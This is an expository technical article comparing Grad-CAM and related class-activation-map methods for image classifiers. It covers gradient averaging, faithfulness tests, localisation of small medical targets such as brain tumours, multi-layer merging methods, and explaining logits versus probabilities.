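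A weaker property holds for any head. If the head's output does not depend on a cell, the gradient there is zero, so HiResCAM leaves the cell dark.

HiResCAM can also run on earlier layers, but its maps are then noisier and no longer guaranteed to highlight only what the model used. Draelos and Carin knew of no class-specific gradient method with that guarantee for every architecture. For sensitive applications, they recommend either CAM on a network built for it or HiResCAM on a network that ends in one fully connected layer.

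### Where averaging does no harm

The last block of a standard ResNet feeds directly into global average pooling, so its gradient is the same at every position in a channel and averaging loses no information. Grad-CAM, CAM and HiResCAM therefore all give the same map at that layer after rescaling.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also agree if the network has several fully connected layers after the pooling. Those layers receive only each channel's mean, so they weight every position in a channel equally.

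The match can fail if a nonlinear function comes between the stored values and the pooling. EfficientNet, another common classifier, also ends in global average pooling, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues stored the output of its last convolution before the activation function, Swish. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and its slope depends on the value in each cell, so the gradient varied by position and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave different maps.

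In a ResNet, the gradient reaches earlier layers through more convolutions and ReLUs. A ReLU may be active in one part of the image and inactive in another, so a channel can affect the class score in one place but not in another. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer to get a finer grid can therefore bring the averaging problem back.

The problem is more visible in some networks and images than in others. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), a study of programs converted into images, compared the two methods on two malware samples and found their maps very similar. According to the study, the differences are likely to be larger at intermediate layers. Two samples are too few to establish how often the methods agree, but they show that a flaw in the formula doesn't always produce an obviously different map.

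### How much of the gradient the average discards

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues put a bound on the error using a matrix $G$ of gradients, with one row per cell and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces every number in a column with the column's mean. This projects the column onto the uniform vector, which has the same value in every cell, and discards each gradient's deviation from that mean.

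Let $W$ be the weights that a map uses and $\Delta A$ a small change to the activations. The gradient predicts how much the class score will change, and the map's weights give their own prediction. The gap between the two is at most

$$\lVert G-W\rVert\,\lVert\Delta A\rVert,$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. In plain words, the error is no larger than the size of the discarded gradient times the size of the change. HiResCAM keeps the whole gradient, so its error in this sense is zero.

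In the first two-cell example, averaging turns the gradients $[2,0]$ into $[1,1]$ and discards $[1,-1]$, which accounts for half of the original sum of squares. In the second, it turns $[1,-1]$ into $[0,0]$ and discards the whole gradient.

The authors also compared the uniform pattern with the best single spatial pattern that all channels could share, scaled up or down for each channel. Singular value decomposition finds this best pattern, which captures as much of the gradient as possible. They prove that Grad-CAM's uniform pattern never captures more than this one, and captures less unless it is itself a best choice.

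In their experiments, even the best pattern held a median of only 30% of the gradient's sum of squares at the deepest layer on 859 brain MRI slices, and 35% on 1,401 photographs. Grad-CAM's weights must therefore have discarded at least 70% of it on a typical MRI slice and at least 65% on a typical photograph.

Those percentages overstate the damage to the map. A wrong weight has no effect in cells where the channel's activation is zero, because the map multiplies the two. The bound also describes the worst possible change to the activations.

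The difference was much smaller in faithfulness tests on 180 images from each dataset, which removed or restored pixels in order of brightness, as in the brain tumour study. HiResCAM did better than Grad-CAM in all four comparisons, but only by about 0.02 in average class probability. These tests have their own weakness, because an image with missing pieces looks unlike anything in the training data.

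A smaller error in this sense doesn't guarantee better localisation either. SVD-Fusion CAM, proposed in the same paper, discards much of the gradient but locates small tumours better than HiResCAM.

### Comparing maps with the locations the network used

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines of 20 kinds of object. They needed networks in which the two methods could disagree, so they modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 to create ResNet-34v and DenseNet-121v, which have an extra convolutional layer and one fully connected layer in place of the pooled head. They trained both networks on image labels alone and tested them on 1,449 images.

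Both networks meet the conditions of the proof, so HiResCAM's map shows the locations that the head used. The researchers measured the Euclidean distance between Grad-CAM's map and HiResCAM's. Across both networks, the average distance for a class ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both on ResNet-34v.

HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but this follows from the proof and is not an independent experimental result. The distances also have no natural scale, so it is hard to tell whether a distance of 0.63 is large enough to mislead someone looking at the map.

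Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless matched the objects better than HiResCAM's, as measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover together. The researchers used the most favourable brightness threshold for each method, class and network. On ResNet-34v, Grad-CAM's overall IoU was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. On DenseNet-121v, the scores were closer, at 29.4% and 28.9%, and HiResCAM led in nine of the 20 classes.

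So the map that less accurately showed the locations the network used overlapped more with the object. Draelos and Carin argue against using IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct, since a network may rely on something outside the object. If a map is known to be faithful, though, IoU is a useful measure of the network. HiResCAM's low scores suggest that these networks relied partly on backgrounds or other objects, although a network that used only a small part of each object would also score low.

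The researchers showed crowd workers pairs of ResNet-34v maps for 250 combinations of image and class. Five workers judged each pair without knowing which method had produced which map. They more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be larger in 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder in all 20, and better focused on the object in 18.

Averaging the gradient can make maps larger because it gives a channel the same weight everywhere. For example, a channel may respond to a whole dog while the classifier head uses that response mainly around the face. HiResCAM then highlights the face, but Grad-CAM highlights the whole dog. In one image that the researchers traced channel by channel, Grad-CAM also gave more weight to channels that happened to cover more of the object.

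For potted plants, by contrast, workers judged HiResCAM's map to be larger 68% of the time and Grad-CAM's 22%. In one example from the paper, Grad-CAM highlighted little besides the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture. Averaging the gradient removed that evidence from Grad-CAM's map, which made the map look more reassuring than it should have.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

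A map is easier to judge when part of the image cannot affect the network's output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues first studied this case mathematically, in a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They cut every connection from the bottom half of the grid to the output and drew the remaining weights at random, as at the start of training.

They proved that, with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is above zero at any cell whose image patch is not completely black. The lower bound they derive increases with the patch's brightness and is the same in the blind half as in the half the network can read.

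Part of this result comes from the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM. With random weights, the sum at a blind cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average output must be above zero. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM has no mechanism that keeps blind areas dark, but not that it highlights them more than other areas. It also covers only untrained networks, which the paper lists as its main limitation.

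They then trained the modified VGG-16 from the previous section, which could not use the bottom 24% of the picture. It still classified images well, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

They made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the visible area and another of the same kind in the blind zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal stacked on another, then cropped them so the lower animal lay mostly in the blind zone.

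Their measure takes the square root of the map's summed squared values in the blind zone, divides it by the same quantity for the whole image, and multiplies the result by 100. A correct map scores 0.

| Method | How it weights a channel | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted mean of positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score when the channel is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
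| Score-CAM | Score when only the areas where the channel is active remain visible | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the measure takes a square root, a score of 22.7 does not mean that 22.7% of the map's brightness was in the blind zone, and a completely uniform map would score 49. Grad-CAM did better than a uniform map, but it still highlighted an animal that could not have affected the prediction.

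Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM don't use gradients, yet they made the same mistake to almost the same degree. This suggests that the cause is the single weight per channel. Choosing that weight more accurately would not solve the problem, because the head uses the channel in one part of the image but not in another.

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM's enlarged map can be blank over pixels that affected the output. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the output. Pixels in the area between can affect cells higher up whose receptive fields include them, but HiResCAM draws the evidence over those cells. Its guarantee applies only to cells in the last layer.

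The test images were also unusually hard for Grad-CAM because each had a matching animal in the blind zone to activate the relevant channels. The scores show how the method can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails on ordinary photographs.

### Two copies of the same class

Rao and colleagues built a similar test called DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". They placed four photographs in a 2×2 grid, passed each one through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classification head. The head for the top-left photograph could not receive information from the other three.

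The photographs in the top-left and bottom-right corners belonged to the same class, while the other two showed different classes. A method that highlights everything that looks like the class will mark both matching photographs. A faithful map for the top-left head has to leave the bottom-right one dark.

Grad-CAM highlighted both copies. The gradient is zero throughout the bottom-right copy, but Grad-CAM averages it with the gradient from the top left, giving each channel one weight for the whole grid. The bottom-right copy activates the same channels as the top-left one, so it is highlighted too. If both copies activated those channels equally, they would receive equal shares of the map.

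Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients located the correct photograph almost perfectly. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately, did too. Rao and colleagues later found the same pattern in larger networks.

An ordinary ResNet does not have the averaging problem at its last block. DiFull replaces the ResNet's pooling over the whole grid with a separate head for each photograph, which makes the gradient zero in three quarters of the grid. The failure on ResNets therefore comes from this change to the network and is not evidence against the usual Grad-CAM map.

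Passing DiFull is also only a minimum requirement, as its authors acknowledge. The test can show that a map has highlighted the wrong photograph, but not which parts of the right photograph the network used. Layer-CAM, for example, passes DiFull, but its maps barely changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the trained weights of a classifier's final layer with random ones. The correlation between the old and new maps was 0.92.

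### When a broader map is useful

Some people use Grad-CAM to outline an object and do not need to know which part of it the classifier used. In weakly supervised segmentation, for example, a system learns to outline objects from training images that have only class labels. Classifiers often rely on a small distinctive part, such as a dog's face, so researchers in this field try to spread the map over the rest of the object.

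Grad-CAM's averaging does some of this without an extra step, and Draelos and Carin accept that it may make the method a better starting point for segmentation. Their IoU results and the crowd workers' judgements support this, although Grad-CAM's advantage on DenseNet-121v was very small.

The benefit also depends on the size of the object. In the photographs that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested, the annotated boxes covered 44% of the image on average, so a broad map could overlap well with them. Grad-CAM's IoU was 37.8%, compared with 34.8% for HiResCAM. For objects that covered less than a tenth of the image, HiResCAM's IoU was higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5% for Grad-CAM.

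Segmentation researchers can compare a broader map with the object's true outline and keep it if the overlap improves. A doctor using the map to check a diagnosis has no outline of the regions the network used, and a broader map can make it seem that the network relied on the heart when it relied on the lungs.

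## Small targets: counting cells and combining layers

Giving each cell its own gradient doesn't help if the whole target fits inside one cell. A doctor looking for a small lesion then sees a single bright blob that covers the lesion and a lot of healthy tissue. This problem depends only on the sizes of the target and the grid, so anyone can check for it before computing a map.

### Counting the cells a target covers

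If a target covers a share $\rho$ of the image and layer $l$ has $N_l$ cells, the target covers

$$n_l=\rho N_l$$

cells. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose this count as a way to choose which layers to explain.

A 30×30-pixel lesion in a 224×224 image covers 900 of 50,176 pixels, or 1.8%. A 7×7 grid has 49 cells, so the lesion covers about 0.9 of a cell.

| Grid | Pixels per cell | Cells covered by a 30×30 lesion | Square target that covers four cells |
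|---|---|---:|---|
| 7×7 | 32×32 | 0.9 | 64×64 pixels |
| 14×14 | 16×16 | 3.5 | 32×32 pixels |
| 28×28 | 8×8 | 14 | 16×16 pixels |
| 56×56 | 4×4 | 56 | 8×8 pixels |

The lesion's share of the image must be measured on the image the network receives. Cropping away the black border of a scan raises that share, but shrinking the whole scan to 224×224 does not change it. A larger input also gives more cells. A ResNet whose last convolutional layer has 7×7 cells for a 224×224 image has 14×14 cells for a 448×448 image.

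Counting cells by area overstates how well the grid can represent thin objects. A bar 5 pixels wide and 200 pixels long has the area of 3.9 cells in a 14×14 grid, but it never fills more than a third of any one cell. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a network to outline objects, the maps missed some bicycles in one of their two published failures. They suggested that a 14×14 map was too coarse for such thin shapes.

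In the other failure, the maps highlighted two people's faces but left out their clothes, probably because the faces were more distinctive. A finer grid would not have fixed this.

### Where the four-cell threshold comes from

Software usually enlarges a map by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. The brightest point then falls at the centre of a cell, so a map succeeds in the pointing game only if the target contains that point. A target narrower than a cell may lie between two centres, and then the peak falls outside it whatever the weights are.

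Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore look for targets at least two cells wide and two high, or about four cells in area. They argue that any stretch two cells long must contain a centre, wherever it starts. A stretch one cell long must contain one too, because the centres are one cell apart. The second cell adds a margin for error, because a 2×2-cell target always contains at least one complete cell.

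Four cells is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb, but Grad-CAM can sometimes locate smaller targets. A randomly placed square target with 90% of a cell's area contains a cell centre 90% of the time.

### Three tumour types on an 8×8 grid

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested the idea on brain MRI slices. They trained EfficientNet-B1 to classify slices as showing one of three types of tumour or no tumour, and it was correct on 97.9% of 1,000 test slices. They then compared maps from the deepest layer, an 8×8 grid, with the tumour outlines in 859 slices.

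The table below includes lift, which is the share of the map's brightness inside the tumour divided by the tumour's share of the image. A uniform map has a lift of 1.

| Tumour | Slices | Mean share of image | Cells covered | Grad-CAM's peak inside tumour | Grad-CAM's median lift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pituitary | 300 | 1.41% | 0.90 | 1.3% | 0.84 |
| Glioma | 254 | 3.86% | 2.47 | 9.4% | 1.30 |
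| Meningioma | 305 | 4.66% | 2.98 | 46.9% | 3.01 |

Grad-CAM's peak landed inside pituitary tumours no more often than a randomly chosen pixel would, which is about 1.4% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the tumours covering less than one cell.

But the grid can't fully explain Grad-CAM's failure. Maps from two other methods, HiResCAM and LayerCAM, hit 5.7% and 12.3% of the same tumours on the same 8×8 grid. Grad-CAM's lift of 0.84 also means its maps were dimmer over the tumour than over the rest of the slice. A coarse grid spreads brightness, which should pull the lift towards 1 but not below it. HiResCAM's lift was 1.61, so at least part of Grad-CAM's failure came from averaging the gradient.

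Gliomas show even more clearly that cell count doesn't predict how well a map will do. They cover nearly as many cells as meningiomas, but Grad-CAM's peak hit them only a fifth as often. The researchers suggest that the classifier uses different evidence for the two tumours. A meningioma has sharp edges and looks fairly uniform, so most of the evidence is inside its outline. A glioma spreads into the surrounding tissue and causes swelling, so the classifier may rely on changes outside the outline, and a faithful map would then miss the tumour. The researchers did not test this explanation, which they could have done by, for example, altering the swollen tissue and rerunning the classifier.

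The cell count therefore limits how precisely a map can show a target, but a target that covers enough cells can still be hard to find.

### LayerCAM: a separate positive weight for each cell

Grad-CAM's single weight per channel works badly in earlier layers, which limits their use as a remedy when the last layer has too few cells.

LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed it to produce usable maps at several depths, with rough positions from the deep layers and fine detail from the shallow ones. It works as follows:

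1. Store the channels of several layers, and backpropagate the class score to each.
2. Set every negative gradient to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining gradient by the activation in the same cell, then add up the channels.
4. Enlarge the maps and merge them.

For one layer, the map is

$$L^c_{\text{Layer}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\Big)\odot A^k\Big).$$

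Suppose an edge channel has the value 5 in three cells, which contain the outlines of a cat, a dog and a sofa. The gradients of the "tiger cat" logit in those cells are 0.4, −0.4 and 0. Their average is zero, so Grad-CAM's map is blank. LayerCAM's map is $[2,0,0]$, which picks out the cat.

For this single channel, HiResCAM gives the same result as LayerCAM after its ReLU. The two methods differ when channels have gradients of opposite sign in the same cell. If a second channel also has the value 5 in the cat's cell, with a gradient of −0.3, it contributes −1.5 there. HiResCAM adds this to the 2 from the first channel and gets 0.5. LayerCAM discards the negative gradient before summing, so its value stays at 2.

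According to *Combi-CAM* (2026), LayerCAM merges its maps by taking the maximum across layers at each position. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports a top-1 localisation accuracy of 51.7% on ImageNet, 4.5% better than LayerCAM. LayerCAM's accuracy would then be about 47% if the 4.5% is a difference, or 49% if it is a ratio. Grad-CAM's original error of 56.51% corresponds to an accuracy of 43.5%, but the results may not be directly comparable because the score depends on how researchers turn a map into a box.

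LayerCAM's advantage over Grad-CAM is smaller when it uses only the last layer. On DenseNet-121, its maps had an IoU of 39.2% with annotated objects, compared with 39.0% for Grad-CAM.

LayerCAM also has a more serious weakness. Its maps barely change when the weights in the final classification layer are replaced with random ones, even though the network can then no longer classify anything, so the maps are weak evidence of how the network made its decision. Averaged over five random draws on 60 MRI slices, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.92 for LayerCAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM.

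The likely cause is that LayerCAM removes negative gradients. Under random weights, about half of the channels in each cell have a positive gradient. With hundreds of channels, the sum over that half is roughly proportional to the cell's total activation, whichever channels are in it, so LayerCAM mostly shows where the layer is active. In HiResCAM, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the result depends much more on the weights.

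In the MRI results, LayerCAM came second in the pointing game with 30.7%, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. Tumours often look different from the tissue around them, so a map of strong activity could find many of them without showing what led to the diagnosis.

### Ways to merge maps

The location of the peak can depend on how the maps are merged. Suppose a coarse map has a value of 1.0 in the left half of a strip and 0.2 in the right half. A finer map divides the strip into quarters, with values of 0.3, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.4 from left to right. The target is in the second quarter, and the third contains an unrelated edge.

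| Rule | Position 1 | Position 2 (target) | Position 3 (unrelated edge) | Position 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The average and the product both put the peak on the target. The maximum leaves a three-way tie, so it works well only if the fine map has already suppressed edges that don't belong to the class.

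*Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) argues that conventional ways of combining layers let background noise obscure shallow features, and it multiplies shallow and deep features instead. But the product is dark wherever the deep map is dark, so multiplying by a sharper map cannot recover a lesion that the last layer missed entirely.

Other methods combine layers in different ways:

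- FullGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret introduced in 2019, adds gradient-based maps from every layer. It also includes the contributions of the layers' bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs.
- Zoom-CAM multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell at all the intermediate layers, then combines the maps to recover small objects.
- Poly-CAM uses a class-specific map from a late layer to pick out relevant detail in earlier ones. It does not use gradients.

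A map merged from several layers loses HiResCAM's guarantee about what its cells add up to. The layers' maps all relate to the same class score at different stages of the network, so adding them counts the same evidence more than once. Rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 before merging also discards its original strength.

Shallow layers contain more class information in some networks than in others. *Relevance-CAM* (2021), which introduced a method for use at intermediate layers, found that even shallow layers extract class-specific features in some networks. A combination of layers that works in one network may therefore add mostly noise in another.

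### Winsor-CAM: using every convolutional layer

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, keep Grad-CAM's single weight per channel but combine maps from every convolutional layer. The name comes from Winsorisation, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with a less extreme limit. The method has six steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map at each convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge the maps to match the finest grid.
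3. Give each layer a score, usually the mean of its channel weights, and set negative scores to zero.
4. Choose a percentile $p$ of the positive scores, and lower any score above it to that value.
5. Rescale the positive scores to between 0.1 and 1, leaving the zeros alone.
6. Multiply each map by its layer's score and add the maps up.

Suppose five layers score −1, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The first layer drops out. Without clipping, the other four get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, so the last one dominates the map. If $p$ is 50, the limit is the median of the positive scores, 2.5. The weights become 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives the other layers much more relative influence.

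Wall and colleagues tested the method on 928 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, using six networks. Their main result was for the photographs that DenseNet-121 classified correctly, where the method achieved an IoU of 46.8%, compared with 39.0% for Grad-CAM.

That figure is a best case because, for each photograph, the researchers tried 11 values of $p$ and reported the one whose map overlapped most with the annotated object. They present this as a simulation of an expert adjusting the map, but an expert would not have the correct outline to compare it with. With the same $p$ for every photograph, IoU was between 44.1% and 44.5%.

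The clipping made little difference. IoU was 44.2% with $p$ set to 0, which gives every layer with a positive score the same weight, and 44.3% with $p$ set to 100, which removes the clipping. A plain average of all the layers scored 42.8%, so most of the remaining gain seems to come from dropping layers whose score was zero or negative.

The choice of DenseNet-121 also favoured combining layers. Wall and colleagues took their Grad-CAM baseline from the final convolutional layer, which in a DenseNet leaves out most of the channels that the classification head uses. Averaging the maps from the last dense block alone raised IoU from 39.0% to 42.5%, probably because it restored many of the missing channels. Adding all the earlier blocks raised it only to 42.8%. Much of the apparent benefit of using many layers may therefore come from correcting the baseline's poor choice of tensor.

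In the other five networks, plain averaging gave a lower IoU than the last layer alone:

| Network | Last layer | Plain average of layers | Winsor-CAM, best $p$ per photograph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DenseNet-121 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 33.4% | 38.6% |
| InceptionV3 | 37.4% | 37.0% | 40.4% |
| VGG-16 | 36.7% | 34.8% | 38.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 31.4% | 30.8% | 35.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.8% | 28.0% | 39.1% |

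Choosing $p$ separately for each photograph added more than 2 points on DenseNet-121. If it added as much on the other networks, it would account for most of Winsor-CAM's lead, which was between 2 and 4 points on those where it led.

The results on endoscopy images of polyps were less consistent. With the best $p$ for each image, Winsor-CAM raised IoU from 8.1% to 29.3% on ResNet-50, but lowered it from 34.2% to 24.1% on EfficientNet-B0. ResNet-50's very low starting IoU may again reflect the choice of tensor, because the last convolution's output in a ResNet doesn't include the skip path.

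Wall and colleagues also measured faithfulness by removing the brightest pixels first. Plain averaging improved this score in five of the six networks on the photographs, even though it lowered IoU in five. A second test, which restored pixels to a blurred image, gave mixed results. The earlier layers may therefore contain evidence that the network uses, even when adding them makes the map match the object less closely.

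FullGrad showed the opposite pattern on DenseNet-121. Its IoU was 43.3%, well above Grad-CAM's 39.0%, but it did slightly worse in the removal test and clearly worse in the restoration test.

### SVD-Fusion CAM: choosing layers by grid size

Combining every layer is wasteful because many of them have the same grid size. A network shrinks its grid at only a few points, so its last several layers may all be 7×7, and combining them adds no spatial detail.

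SVD-Fusion CAM, the method that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose, uses at most one layer of each grid size. It takes the deepest layer of that size, which should contain the most class-specific features. The rest of the method works as follows:

1. Arrange the layer's gradients in a matrix with one row per cell and one column per channel.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the few strongest spatial patterns in the matrix, and rebuild the gradients from those alone.
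3. Multiply the rebuilt gradients by the activations cell by cell, add up the channels and apply a ReLU.
4. Rescale each layer's map to between 0 and 1, enlarge it, and take a weighted average of the maps.

The method therefore keeps more of the gradient than Grad-CAM and less than HiResCAM. It took 3% longer than Grad-CAM.

The researchers chose the layers and weights on separate sets of images. For MRI, the best combination was a 30×30 layer and the 8×8 layer with equal weights. For PASCAL VOC, it was a 28×28 layer weighted one third and the 7×7 layer weighted two thirds. The finer layer had more weight for MRI, where the targets were smaller, as expected from the cell count.

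To test whether merging layers is enough by itself, they applied the same merging rule to SVD-Grad-CAM, which behaves much like Grad-CAM because it cleans up each channel's gradients and then averages them into a single weight.

| Weighting | Layers | MRI pointing game | MRI lift | VOC pointing game | VOC IoU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One weight per channel | Deepest | 20.5% | 1.63 | 90.0% | 37.5% |
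| One weight per channel | Two merged | 18.7% | 1.47 | 90.5% | 35.1% |
| Separate weight per cell | Deepest | 25.8% | 2.19 | 91.2% | 29.0% |
| Separate weight per cell | Two merged | 43.3% | 2.31 | 94.7% | 26.1% |

Adding the finer layer made the MRI maps worse when each channel had a single weight, but raised the pointing-game score by 17.5 points when each channel had separate weights for different locations. This fits the problem with edge channels, since a single weight brightens similar edges throughout the brain, while separate weights can brighten the edges at the tumour more.

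The comparison somewhat favored SVD-Fusion CAM, because the researchers had chosen the layers and their weights to suit it. SVD-Grad-CAM might have done better with a different combination. The researchers also did not merge HiResCAM or LayerCAM maps from the same two layers, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the singular value decomposition and how much would come from any method that weights each cell separately.

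### When a finer layer helps

Merging helped much more with small objects than with large ones. It raised the pointing-game score by 21.4 points in the 103 photographs where the object covered less than 5% of the image, but by only 1.0 point in the 817 where it covered more than 35%. A curve fitted to the photographs predicted a gain of 17.4 points for tumours of the average size in the MRI set, and the measured gain was 17.5. The researchers warn against giving this match too much weight because the estimates for each size group are uncertain.

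The three tumour types fit the pattern less well. On the 30×30 grid, a pituitary tumour covers an average of 12.7 cells instead of 0.90, and merging raised the pointing-game score for these tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%. The researchers cite this nearly fourfold increase as evidence for the cell-count explanation. But the score for meningiomas, which were already much larger than pituitary tumours, rose slightly more in percentage points, from 53.4% to 75.1%. Gliomas gained only 9 points. The map still missed most pituitary tumours, even at an average of 12.7 cells each.

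The researchers also looked for the object size above which merging stops helping, by running the comparison on all the photographs and then on sets restricted to smaller and smaller objects. Over the full set, merging reduced both IoU and the share of brightness inside the object. It improved both measures once the average object size fell below a threshold between 6.7% and 9.3% of the image, or 3.3 to 4.5 cells on the 7×7 grid. This agrees with the four-cell estimate, but there are two reasons to treat the agreement with caution.

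These averages cover sets that also contain much smaller objects, so they don't give the size at which merging stops helping an individual object. The four-cell argument concerns where the peak falls, and merging improved pointing-game results at every object size, though by less for large objects.

The cell count is most useful as a warning that a single-layer map is likely to place lesions poorly, which happens when they cover fewer than about four cells of the last layer. In that case, a finer layer with a separate weight for each cell is worth adding. For large objects, the researchers recommend using the deepest layer alone, which gives a more compact map.

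### How far the comparison can be trusted

The study covers only two datasets and two networks from the EfficientNet family. The researchers computed every competing method at the deepest layer, which they acknowledge puts LayerCAM at a disadvantage because it is designed to use shallower layers. SVD-Fusion CAM (43.3%) and LayerCAM (30.7%) therefore differ in the number of layers used, two versus one, as well as in weighting method.

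They also chose the layers by how well the maps matched annotated tumours and objects, so the method's good localisation results are unsurprising. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. In the removal test on 180 MRI slices, where lower is better, the merged maps scored 0.51, worse than both the same method at the deepest layer alone (0.45) and Grad-CAM (0.47). In the restoration test, where higher is better, the merged and single-layer maps scored almost the same (0.847 and 0.845), and Grad-CAM scored 0.823.

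The researchers attribute the poor removal score to the test. With a finely detailed map, the test removes scattered pixels, which leaves an image unlike any real scan. This may be right, especially since merging did not hurt the removal score on photographs. But the score would also be poor if the merged map ranked the evidence less accurately, and the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

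## Choosing the class score: evidence shared between classes

Changing the layer or giving each cell its own weight doesn't determine which number Grad-CAM should take the gradient of. Grad-CAM usually uses the logit of one class, and Birchfield still describes the method that way in 2026. The gradient of that logit shows what raises the class's score. But a softmax classifier chooses between classes by comparing their scores, so a feature that raises two scores equally doesn't help separate them.

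### Two birds with the same body

Suppose a network with global average pooling and one linear layer has to tell bird species c from species d. Both have a blue body, but their wing marks differ. One channel responds to the body, one to c's wing mark and one to d's. For a photograph of c, the pooled values of these channels are 2, 1 and 0. The linear weights are (3, 1, 0) for c and (3, 0, 1) for d, so the logits are

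$$y_c=3\times2+1\times1+0\times0=7,\qquad y_d=3\times2+0\times1+1\times0=6.$$

The body contributes 6 of the 7 points in class c's score. It also contributes 6 points to class d's score, so c's lead over d comes entirely from the wing mark.

If the body and the wing mark each occupy one cell, the maps have the following values, leaving out a constant factor that rescaling removes anyway:

| Target score | Body | Wing mark | Body, rescaled | Wing mark, rescaled |
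|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logit of c | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Logit of d | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit of c minus logit of d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit of c minus 0.6 × logit of d | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

The two logit maps look almost the same, although they are for different species. Someone who saw only the map for c might conclude that the network recognised the species by its blue body. Subtracting d's logit from c's leaves only the wing mark on the map.

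The last row uses a partial subtraction, which reduces the body's weight to $3-0.6\times3=1.2$. The body's value in the map is then $1.2\times2=2.4$, so it is still the brightest part. The wing mark becomes the brightest only when the subtraction strength exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83.

### Taking the gradient of the probability

Another way to compare classes is to explain the probability instead of the logit. Write $p_c$ for the probability of class c and $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the stored activations. Then

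$$\nabla p_c=p_c\Big(\nabla y_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla y_j\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all classes, including c. The formula subtracts the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. If a feature raises every logit by the same amount, the two terms in the brackets are equal and its gradient is zero.

With only two bird species, $p_c$ is 0.73 and $p_d$ is 0.27. The formula reduces to $p_cp_d(\nabla y_c-\nabla y_d)$, which is about 0.20 times the gradient of the full difference $y_c-y_d$. Rescaling removes the factor of 0.20, so the probability map highlights only the wing mark.

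Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proved the equivalent result for whole Grad-CAM maps. If $E_k$ is the logit map for class $k$ before the ReLU, the probability map is

$$p_c\sum_{k\ne c}p_k(E_c-E_k).$$

A single backward pass from the probability therefore compares c with every other class, giving more weight to the more likely ones. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 classified a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, but the probability map did not.

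Users may not know whether a heatmap was computed from a logit or a probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found that some implementations of Grad-CAM use probabilities instead of logits. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that classifiers in PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, usually end without a softmax. A script that takes the class score from a PyTorch network's output will therefore usually use a logit, but the same script would use a probability if the network included the softmax.

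### Why the probability map can vanish

As $p_c$ approaches 1, the weighted average in the formula approaches $\nabla y_c$, so the difference between them shrinks to zero. With two classes, the factor in front of the logit difference is $p_c(1-p_c)$, which falls from 0.20 at $p_c = 0.73$ to about 0.001 at $p_c = 0.999$.

Rescaling the map would undo this in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, a probability of $1-10^{-15}$ becomes exactly 1, and the contribution of $\nabla y_c$ disappears. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not.

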